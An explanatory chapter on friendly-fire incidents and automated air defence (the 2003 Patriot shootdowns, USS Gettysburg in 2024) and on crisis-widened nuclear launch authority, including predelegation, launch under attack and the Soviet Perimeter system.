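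## Aircraft classified as missiles: Patriot in 2003 and the Gettysburg in 2024

The operator who shot down Flight PS752 apparently thought he was firing at a cruise missile. A missile heading for a radar or a ship may arrive within a minute, and nobody is aboard to hear a radio warning or turn away. Rules of engagement therefore commonly let a crew fire at a missile in self-defence without asking permission, even when the crew would need permission to fire at an aircraft.

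When the threat level rises, a crew gains more authority to fire on anything around it. It can also gain more authority to fire on a single object because of how a computer or an operator has classified that object. If a friendly aircraft is classified as an incoming missile, the crew no longer needs approval from a headquarters that might have recognised the aircraft, and it has very little time to notice the mistake.

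American Patriot batteries worked under rules like this during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles and that it had no assigned role against aircraft. The batteries could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. A crew had no task that called for shooting at an unidentified aircraft, but could fire if the computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile.

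### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), an engagement goes through roughly the following steps.

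1. The radar detects an object and tracks it.
2. The computer classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. It uses the flight path and other features, including whether the object answers an IFF query.
3. The crew adds information from outside the battery and applies the rules of engagement.
4. The crew or the computer decides to fire.
5. The missile flies towards the target, and the crew can still abort it on the way.

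Patriot's two operating modes differ at the fourth step. Semi-automatic mode requires human approval for each shot, while automatic mode leaves the crew only a veto. Hawley's main criticism of automatic mode is that operators have few opportunities to influence the computer's reasoning along the way, so in practice they either accept the whole process or halt it.

The designers adapted this mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone authorized it to start, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a nuclear war, in which the risk of a wrong shot would have mattered little. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. He calls its engagement logic "brittle" because it works badly in unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service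 in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

The Army changed its practice when it adapted Patriot to intercept ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for operators to control each step of an engagement. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft, though there were anecdotal reports of close calls, and the Army came away confident in the system. By 2003, batteries were running in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the computer's classification of an object could determine whether anyone had to approve the shot.

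### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Sources date the first Patriot shootdown of 2003 to 22 or 23 March. Both dates are correct because the missile struck at 23:48 Greenwich time on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives both times in its summary of the British inquiry.

The Tornado, a British strike aircraft with a crew of two, was returning from a mission over Iraq as the second of a pair. It had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The crew of a nearby Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. According to FlightGlobal, the Tornado was 25 km away. Both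 men aboard died instantly.

The first of several contributory factors the inquiry listed was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile. The programmers had based it on the many types available worldwide, so it was very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met it. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. In signal detection terms, the battery had a low threshold for declaring a missile, which might have made sense against an enemy with many unfamiliar weapons. But *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an analysis by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, reports that nobody expected such missiles in the area, so the low threshold was hard to justify.

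Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation is a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

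The crew may also have counted the missing reply twice by treating it as separate confirmation of the computer's label, which was already partly based on it.

### A battery on its own

The battery was working without its headquarters, which the Army calls operating autonomously. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a crew with more information about the airspace would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

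McCarthy (2013), in the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, asks why commanders let the battery operate in this condition. The radio relay was too slow for the crew to ask about an object that would arrive in a minute, so Mode 4 was their only way to identify a friendly aircraft. The battalion accepted this because ground troops at Camp Doha needed protection from Iraqi missiles. It is unclear whether anyone weighed the danger to friendly aircraft. If nobody did, the threat to the troops had weakened a safeguard that nobody had formally decided to relax.

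The crew's training also made a quick shot more likely. The Army taught Patriot crews to react fast, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms or the particular weapons Iraq might use. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The pilot had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base, but those procedures did not account for the positions of Patriot batteries. Another procedure covered aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew that did not know about the failure could not use it.

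### "Perceived self-defense"

U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, conducted its own investigation. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command concluded that the crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules. It blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence. Nobody faced charges or discipline.

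The British inquiry also found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but it counted those rules among the causes. It judged that they were not robust enough to prevent a crew from misclassifying a friendly aircraft and firing on it in self-defence.

The British criticism is the more useful of the two for preventing another accident. The self-defence rule depended on the classification, so it could not protect an aircraft that the computer had misclassified. A rule that also required a second type of evidence, such as confirmation from another radar, might have saved the Tornado. A battery waiting for confirmation could lose its radar to a real anti-radiation missile, but that risk would have been small where such missiles were unlikely.

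### The F-16 that fired back

A few days later, on 25 March, another Patriot system labelled an American F-16 as hostile but did not launch a missile, according to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a brief news item from the following week. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the fighter bombed a radar after a Patriot system mistakenly tracked it. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile site.

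The public accounts of this incident are short, but together they suggest that the battery misclassified the aircraft and tracked it, and that the pilot then took the battery for an enemy and attacked. The battery's mistake provoked an attack from its own side even though the battery had not fired. Nothing suggests that the exchange went any further.

### The safeguard that failed on 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot battery fired, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone switched a launcher to ready.

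On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director, who directed the battle at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, he only wanted to be prepared. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher fired when it became ready.

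The missile was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found an American F/A-18 fighter instead. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The missile killed him instantly. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

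Early accounts describe the F/A-18 as another aircraft that Patriot mistook for a missile, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) does the same. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) In Hawley's later account, the computer raised a false alarm without misclassifying the F/A-18, and the missile then homed in on the fighter because it was nearby. Better IFF on the fighter might therefore not have prevented the false alarm, although it could have shown the crew that a friendly aircraft was in the area.

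The new safeguard also contributed, because commanders had given the launcher switch two functions, preparing to fire and withholding permission to fire. An order meant to raise readiness therefore also removed the last human approval. As in June 1980, when a fixed rule sent Pacific Command's aircraft into the air, the officer had not intended the result.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and a product of hindsight. The director and the crews had acted as the Army had trained them, and in the seconds available they had no particular reason to doubt the track.

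### 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements definitely succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Automatic mode was built for this task, so the case against it has to rest on how it handled aircraft.

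Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for each of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. Because it engaged so few missiles, even that rate meant that two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were of friendly aircraft. For that share to stay below 1%, Patriot could have hit no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 flights.

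The Board described three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared far less information than commanders tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft.

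### Trusting the system

In 2004, Army Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how such shootdowns had become likely. He was worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues read the classified inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

They traced the problem back many years. A series of tests had shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully correct the fault when they upgraded the software, and the crews' training and procedures did not include warnings about it. Over the same period, the operators' job gradually changed from controlling engagements to supervising a computer. The Army continued to train them mainly in fixed routines and often gave important positions to inexperienced people.

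For 12 years, Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had deteriorated, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Hawley calls the result "unwarranted trust". A crew can formally approve or veto a shot but doesn't know enough to tell when the computer is wrong, so the computer in effect decides. This helps reconcile two accounts of the Tornado shootdown. The British inquiry says the crew decided to launch, while Hawley links both shootdowns to automatic mode. If the crew had learned always to accept the computer's label, it made little practical difference whether the system needed their approval to fire or would fire unless they vetoed it.

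Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had argued against relying on automatic mode since the early years of the programme. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but the Army did not act on it. However, the Army's board of inquiry also criticised the emphasis on "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board recommended similar changes. Hawley does think that saturation attacks require automation and that operators who trust the system too little can also cause failures.

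### The restrictions after the shootdowns

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage anything, even in self-defence, and required an Air Force controller to authorise each shot. Hawley does not mention a ban on automatic mode itself, but the new rule made that mode pointless because the computer could no longer fire without outside approval.

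The errors had led to tighter control in the middle of a war. This prevented further shootdowns but left the troops exposed, because a ballistic missile could often have landed before a controller answered. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war and no more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against the threat that had justified automatic mode. The Air Force still held engagement authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

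The Army also added more oversight of firing decisions and began teaching operators how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the training was still too short. Similar errors continued in tests, especially when operators faced situations they had not practised.

### USS Gettysburg, 21–22 December 2024

Two decades later, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles. The ship was directing air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been attacking ships in the region for more than a year. On 21 December, the carrier's aircraft struck Houthi positions for the first time. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, and the carrier group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's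 *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. The times below come mainly from Shukla's reading of it and are three hours behind local time.

| Greenwich time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg loses Link 16, a network that shares the positions and identities of ships and aircraft, for about three hours |
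| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report dropping their weapons and start to return, while a radar aircraft tracks eight more incoming threats |
| 21:09 | American ships fire at incoming missiles |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two approaching objects |
| About 23:25 | The Gettysburg fires at the first object in self-defence |
| About 40 seconds later | The Gettysburg fires at the second |

Both objects were F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first was flying at 300 knots, passing 2,000 feet, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and rescuers picked them up. The second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. Air Force Times reports that the Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet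 but did not fire at it.

### How the jets lost their identity

The Gettysburg had several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, and most of them were working badly. In the week before the shootdown, its IFF failed an average of eleven times a day. It failed another five times in the last five hours, and nobody reported this to the strike group's commanders. The sailors on duty did not know the system was down at the critical moment, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

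The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. Observers on board believed all friendly aircraft had returned. When the two jets appeared, someone labelled them "unknown".

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the strike group was under "Air Warning Red". He says its ships had orders to engage anything they had not positively identified as friendly, which made this label dangerous. These orders were close to what the Army calls "weapons free", so when the Gettysburg's identification systems failed, friendly aircraft became possible targets.

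Eyer also describes a safeguard in the cruiser's missile system, which automatically queries a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid reply on Mode 5, the current encrypted IFF mode. But he says software faults sometimes delayed those replies inside the ship's computers. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so his account of the orders and the software is less certain than the official findings. Both accounts agree that the IFF was faulty and that people could still have prevented the shot.

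### Nobody stopped it

The Gettysburg's captain made the final decision to fire after dealing with two other officers in the ship's combat centre, and the investigators blamed him more than anyone else. He had lost track of what was happening around the ship, and his team could not help him recover. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available on board. They also criticised sailors throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and not voicing their doubts.

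The strike group worked under what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates carry out the commander's intentions unless a superior overrules them. The Gettysburg did not need the carrier's approval to fire, but officers on the carrier could have stopped it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer responsible for monitoring the battle for the strike group took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. TWZ reports that people on the Gettysburg either ignored or did not hear calls to stop firing.

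Like Patriot's automatic mode, this arrangement depended on a person vetoing a launch in time. The two launches were 40 seconds apart, so only an almost immediate order to stop could have prevented the second. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose identification systems and data links all work, and that the Navy should have imposed tighter control once it had reason to doubt them. The ship's crew was not reporting the failures, which made it hard for commanders to do so.

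The ship and the carrier had also had little practice together, operating as a group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Gettysburg had rejoined the carrier three days before the shootdown, and its crew had not taken part in planning the strike. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names as causes a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

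Central Command had excused the Patriot crew of 2003 for firing in perceived self-defence, but the Navy did not excuse the Gettysburg's captain on the same grounds. The difference is reasonable, because the Patriot crew could see nothing that contradicted the computer's label, while the Gettysburg had several pieces of information showing that the aircraft were friendly. The investigators also thought the captain could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. Eyer had feared that the Navy would blame one captain and ignore wider failures, but the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he too had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

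### Faults in other ships

The cruiser's IFF problem was partly a software fault in Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes also carried. A Navy official told TWZ that the fault existed across the fleet. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and the Navy had found several risky faults in their Aegis software. The Navy has spent over $55 million on corrections since the shootdown.

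A shared fault weakens one of the usual checks on a wrong classification. A captain who is unsure about an aircraft can ask another ship, but if both ships run the same software, both may miss the aircraft's IFF reply. Their agreement would then be weak evidence, just as SAC and the Pentagon could not confirm each other's screens in June 1980. But a fault that affected so many ships cannot by itself explain why the Gettysburg fired.

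In response to the shootdown, commanders sharply reduced flights and adopted more restrictive air-defence procedures. The Gettysburg had hit a friendly aircraft, so its error did not give the Houthis an attack to retaliate for.

### Separating automation from the other causes

In March 2026, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, also to friendly fire. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compared the case with the Gettysburg and asked whether a crew, its software or both had failed to recognise the aircraft's IFF. Later press reports instead blamed a piloted Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, a pilot can make the same kind of mistake without an automated system choosing the target. But pilots also rely on radar and IFF, so faulty equipment may still have contributed.

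Automation contributed most directly to the death of Nathan White. In semi-automatic mode, the order to ready the launchers would only have readied them, and an operator would still have had to authorise the shot. Interference caused the false track and the director's misunderstanding led to the order, but the missile launched because the system was in automatic mode.

Automation's part in the loss of the Tornado is harder to isolate. The computer misclassified the aircraft, but it applied criteria that people had made too broad. Human approval would have helped only if the crew had been ready to question the classification. On the Gettysburg, the software may have failed to provide information that would have saved the aircraft, but the captain and his officers decided that they were under attack and fired.

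The faulty equipment would probably have done less harm on a quiet day. The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing all week, but the ship is not known to have fired on a friendly aircraft until the night of the Houthi attack. This suggests that the higher threat level mattered, though not conclusively, because that night the crew also had a broken data link, a landing helicopter and an unusual number of returning jets. Some of those jets were in the air because commanders had kept them up to help defend the ships against the attack.

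The threat level had a different effect in Kuwait in 2003. A battery went into service without proper communications because ground troops were in danger, and the self-defence rule let it fire on the computer's classification. By 2 April, commanders had tightened control because of the Tornado shootdown, and that precaution helped cause the next death. Restricting authority after an error therefore does not guarantee safety if the people giving orders do not understand how the machine will respond to those orders.

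## Nuclear launch authority that widens in a crisis

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide whether to fire before it could consult its headquarters. Nuclear planners have long worried about a far worse version of this problem, in which an attack kills a country's leaders or cuts their communications before they can order a response. The United States dealt with it partly by authorising commanders in advance and partly by preparing to launch its missiles before incoming ones landed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to an official in a bunker if contact with the leadership was lost.

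### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower gave the military advance permission to use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. He signed a broader authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions to commanders in late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the release of these instructions after four decades of secrecy. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They included the heads of SAC and of American forces in Europe.

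In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Lyndon Johnson, who had approved essentially the same instructions that March. The table is based on the National Security Archive's account of that summary.

| Event | What a commander could do | Duty to consult the President |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approach the United States, or a submarine is about to fire missiles at it | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
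| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | The head of SAC could order an attack on Soviet territory | Make every effort to reach him that did not endanger the command |
| Soviet forces attack American forces overseas | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack | The same, with an exception for emergency action to avert a catastrophic defeat |

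The American commander in Europe could have answered even a non-nuclear attack on his forces with nuclear weapons, for example if the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery.

Eisenhower rewrote parts of the instructions himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought delegating the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven officers to read the instructions. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the President or a successor.

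But a commander still had to judge that an attack was under way and that he could not reach the President. Feaver and Geers point out that no technical lock could guard against a mistaken judgement, because a lock that needed a code from Washington would have stopped him from acting when Washington was out of reach. The commander had to hold everything required to issue a valid order, so his subordinates could not have told an unauthorised order from a proper one. Some commanders also understood their authority more broadly than the text allowed. General Curtis LeMay, then head of SAC, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack.

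Feaver and Geers also give the case for advance instructions. Most politicians in the legal line of succession would have known little about nuclear war plans, and an attack on Washington could have killed many of them at once. Communications that could survive any attack would have been prohibitively expensive, if they were possible at all, while advance instructions cost almost nothing.

Predelegation normally depended on an attack, not the alert level, but crises and alerts directly widened some permissions. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander in Europe, received advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. In 1964 Johnson agreed to release American nuclear air-defence weapons to Canadian forces after a surprise attack or a declaration of DEFCON 1, the highest of five American readiness levels.

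### What Johnson changed in 1968

By 1968 the instructions had the code name Furtherance. On 14 October, Johnson's advisers asked him to revise them. *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) records that the existing orders called for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the United States came under attack and the President was dead or missing. The advisers proposed three changes:

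- Commanders could respond against either country instead of both, and the response could be limited, since the attack might be small or accidental.
- They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.
- There would be two documents instead of one. The second was a reference list of nuclear agreements with other governments.

Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson that the change was essential and added, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed, and Johnson approved the revision the next day.

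Under the old orders, an unauthorised launch by one Soviet crew could have led to the destruction of two countries if it had killed the President or made him unreachable. The revision reduced the harm that would follow if a commander mistook an accident for an attack, and it spared a country that had done nothing, but it did not make the mistake any less likely.

These notes describe a response that commanders were ordered to carry out, which is hard to reconcile fully with Bundy's summary of what they were allowed to do. In *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, Burr (2012) calls the earlier response nearly automatic, but censors have removed most of the text of the 1964 instructions, so nobody outside government can check how much choice a commander had. The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of these authorities in 1976, and it is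 not publicly known whether any survive.

### Launch under attack

Launch under attack means firing land-based missiles after sensors have detected an incoming strike but before it lands. It keeps the decision with the President, but leaves little time to make it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, a missile from Russia is in flight for half an hour, and the launch process takes two minutes for American land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves at most 28 and 18 minutes, respectively, for everything else, including the President's decision.

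In that time, warning crews must detect the launch and judge whether it is real, and senior officers must find the President and explain the options. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Marsh estimated about twice as long, presumably because she allowed so little time for assessing the warning.

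The pressure to launch quickly comes mainly from the land-based missiles, because Russia knows where they are. Submarines hidden at sea would survive an attack and could fire later. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a Strategic Air Command history suggested in 1968 that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles that might pin down American missiles in their silos. Planners wrote launch-under-attack options into the nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

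Under a system called Positive Control, which Eisenhower approved in 1958, leaders could send SAC's bombers into the air on a warning, and the crews would turn back unless they received a second order to attack. A President cannot recall missiles after launching them, even if the warning turns out to be false.

Published timelines do not show how a higher alert level would change the steps, but some effects are easy to infer. A higher alert can save time between the warning and the launch order if senior officers are already at their posts and the President is already near a secure telephone and familiar with the options. It saves little time on the launch itself, since missile crews are on duty every day. Because the incoming missiles' flight time stays the same, the time saved might give the President a few more minutes to think.

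However, in a crisis the President would already think an attack more likely. The President's formal authority would be the same at every alert level, but the President would probably need less evidence to order a launch.

American forces openly accept more false alarms in one kind of missile warning. A partly censored Strategic Command instruction, summarized by the Nautilus Institute (2026), covers warnings of missile attacks within a region, as opposed to attacks on the United States itself. It accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert the people in danger. This tradeoff is sensible if the warning only sends troops to shelters, but riskier if it also releases a counterattack.

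### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders faced the same short flight times and also feared that an American strike on Moscow would leave nobody alive to order retaliation. Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, was their solution. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe it as a sequence:

1. Someone activates the system. By most accounts, this would be a senior leader in a crisis.
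2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are dead too and transfers launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.
5. That official decides whether to launch.

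Perimeter thus amounted to predelegation that took effect when triggered by sensors. Turning it on changed the Soviet Union's posture by making it possible to launch without going through the leadership.

Much of this account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems and later spoke to Western researchers, and few public documents exist to check it against. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous because a person takes the last step, though popular versions describe a machine that would launch by itself. It is unclear how much freedom that person would have to refuse. Writers also disagree about whether the system was meant to stay off in peacetime. Russian officers have said since the Cold War that it still exists, but outsiders do not know what it now monitors or how far Russia has automated it.

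### The argument that it calms leaders

The best argument for Perimeter is that it reduces the pressure to fire on a false alarm. A leader who sees warning of an attack and expects to lose all means of retaliation within minutes has a strong incentive to fire at once. Knowing that retaliation will follow even after a devastating strike, the leader can wait to find out whether the warning is false. Similar reasoning supported American predelegation, which presidents approved partly to reduce the danger of an all-out nuclear exchange.

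This fits the formula for the best decision threshold. Assured retaliation makes a miss (waiting through a real attack) less harmful, because the country can still respond afterward. If a miss became only a tenth as harmful, a leader should demand ten times stronger evidence before launching.

There is little evidence that this happened in practice. Perimeter reportedly entered service in 1985, too late to affect the response to Petrov's alarm, and nobody has shown that it influenced Yeltsin's decision to wait in 1995. The American record also gives some reason for doubt, because by the late 1970s the United States had submarines that could retaliate after any first strike, yet it still added options to launch its land-based missiles early. An assured second strike does not guarantee that a government will plan to wait, even though it may make waiting safer.

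Critics reply that such systems only move the risk of error from the leader's reading of a warning to the sensors, the communications link and whoever is left holding the authority. Perimeter required its sensors to register an explosion and the link to be down, which is a much stricter test than a radar track. In an invented example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance during a crisis that the sensors register an explosion that is not an American attack, and a 1 in 100 chance that the link is down at any given moment. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But a Soviet warhead that exploded by accident near Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the link at the same time, so the chance of both might be close to 1 in 1,000.

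Like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, the official in the bunker would then have to detect the mistake without being able to call anyone who knew more. But he would not be under attack in the next minute and could wait for the link to return. How much this would help depends on his orders, which are secret.

### The bear at Duluth

American forces went to DEFCON 3 on 22 October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. The same day, Air Defense Command sent 161 interceptors from 28 squadrons to 16 other airfields, so that a Soviet strike could not destroy them all at their bases. The interceptors carried nuclear weapons for use against bombers. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, describes this as the first flight of its kind that the command had ordered.

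Some of the airfields were poorly prepared. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the only available hangar had a doorway 18 inches too low for the tail of an F-106 interceptor. Most of these bases had a single, non-military communications line to the centres that directed regional air defence. Commanders had too few guards, so they drafted airmen from other jobs.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the air-defence direction centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and shot at it. The centre raised a sabotage alarm across the region. An alarm also sounded for the interceptor squadron at Duluth. Its crews could not tell what the alarm meant, so as a precaution they started their alert F-106s towards take-off. Officers worked out what had happened and recalled the aircraft before any left the ground. Investigators later concluded that the intruder was a large animal, probably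 a bear. The base changed its alarm system.

Scott Sagan's better-known version takes place at Volk Field. According to Racket, a Minnesota news site, a wiring mistake there meant the sabotage warning set off the wrong alarm, which sent nuclear-armed interceptors towards the runway. A call to Duluth revealed the error. In many retellings, an officer then drove on to the runway flashing his lights to stop the aircraft.

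Both accounts may be true, since one alarm could have misled two bases. The official history records that interceptors moved to Volk Field from Indiana that day, so aircraft were there to respond. But the evidence for the take-off order at Duluth is stronger. The historians wrote soon after the crisis and drew on the fighter group's own report, which explains why Duluth later changed its alarms. The Volk Field version may have put the Duluth incident in the wrong place.

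In both versions, the guard mistook a bear for a saboteur, and an ambiguous or miswired alarm made a local security problem look like an air attack. Because of the higher alert, armed aircraft were ready to respond to the alarm, with orders to leave quickly. People stopped the take-off by finding out in time what the alarm meant. If Sagan's account is right, the check at Volk Field depended on a telephone call at a time when most dispersal bases had only one line.

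Taking off would not by itself have started a nuclear war, because the interceptor pilots still needed a target and an order to engage it. But Sagan told Racket that in these single-pilot aircraft only the pilot's training and determination prevented the weapon's use. A pilot who believed that war had begun might also have mistaken one of the many American bombers for a Soviet one. SAC had dispersed its aircraft on 23 October without telling the air-defence forces, and eight B-47 bombers arrived at Duluth unannounced. According to McMullen and colleagues, the regional headquarters lacked some of the route information it needed to let SAC's bombers pass safely through its defences.

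### A missile heading for Tampa

America's missile-warning radars faced north, towards the Soviet Union, so during the crisis the military hurriedly turned other radars towards Cuba in a project called Falling Leaves. On the morning of 28 October, operators at the radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported to NORAD that a missile would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, a satellite had appeared on the instruments while someone was running a simulation tape, and the operators mistook the combination for a real launch.

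The new system began to raise alarms before a second radar, one of its main means of checking them, was ready. That radar, at Thomasville, Alabama, might have contradicted the alarms, but the project was still modifying it. McMullen and colleagues record that technicians finished the work only on 29 October and that the missile-warning team took over the radar the next morning.

In Sagan's account, the alarm ended when 9:02 passed and nobody reported an explosion. No forces appear to have moved in response, perhaps because a missile from Cuba would have left almost no time to act. Waiting worked as a check only because the predicted attack was a single missile that would not have destroyed the ability to retaliate. A false warning of hundreds of missiles would have put much more pressure on leaders to act before impact. The cause of the Cuba alarm resembled that of the November 1979 false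 alarm.

Neither alarm led to escalation, and no Soviet reaction to either is known. By coincidence, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that morning that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The episodes are good evidence that small mistakes can have larger consequences during a higher alert, since on a normal night the bear would not have created a risk of interceptors launching while officers feared war. They are weaker evidence about launch decisions, because neither warning is known to have reached Kennedy.

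### Automation as a threat

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether automation could also make a government's aggressive nuclear threats more believable. A threat of nuclear war against a nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a computer can't back out as easily, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

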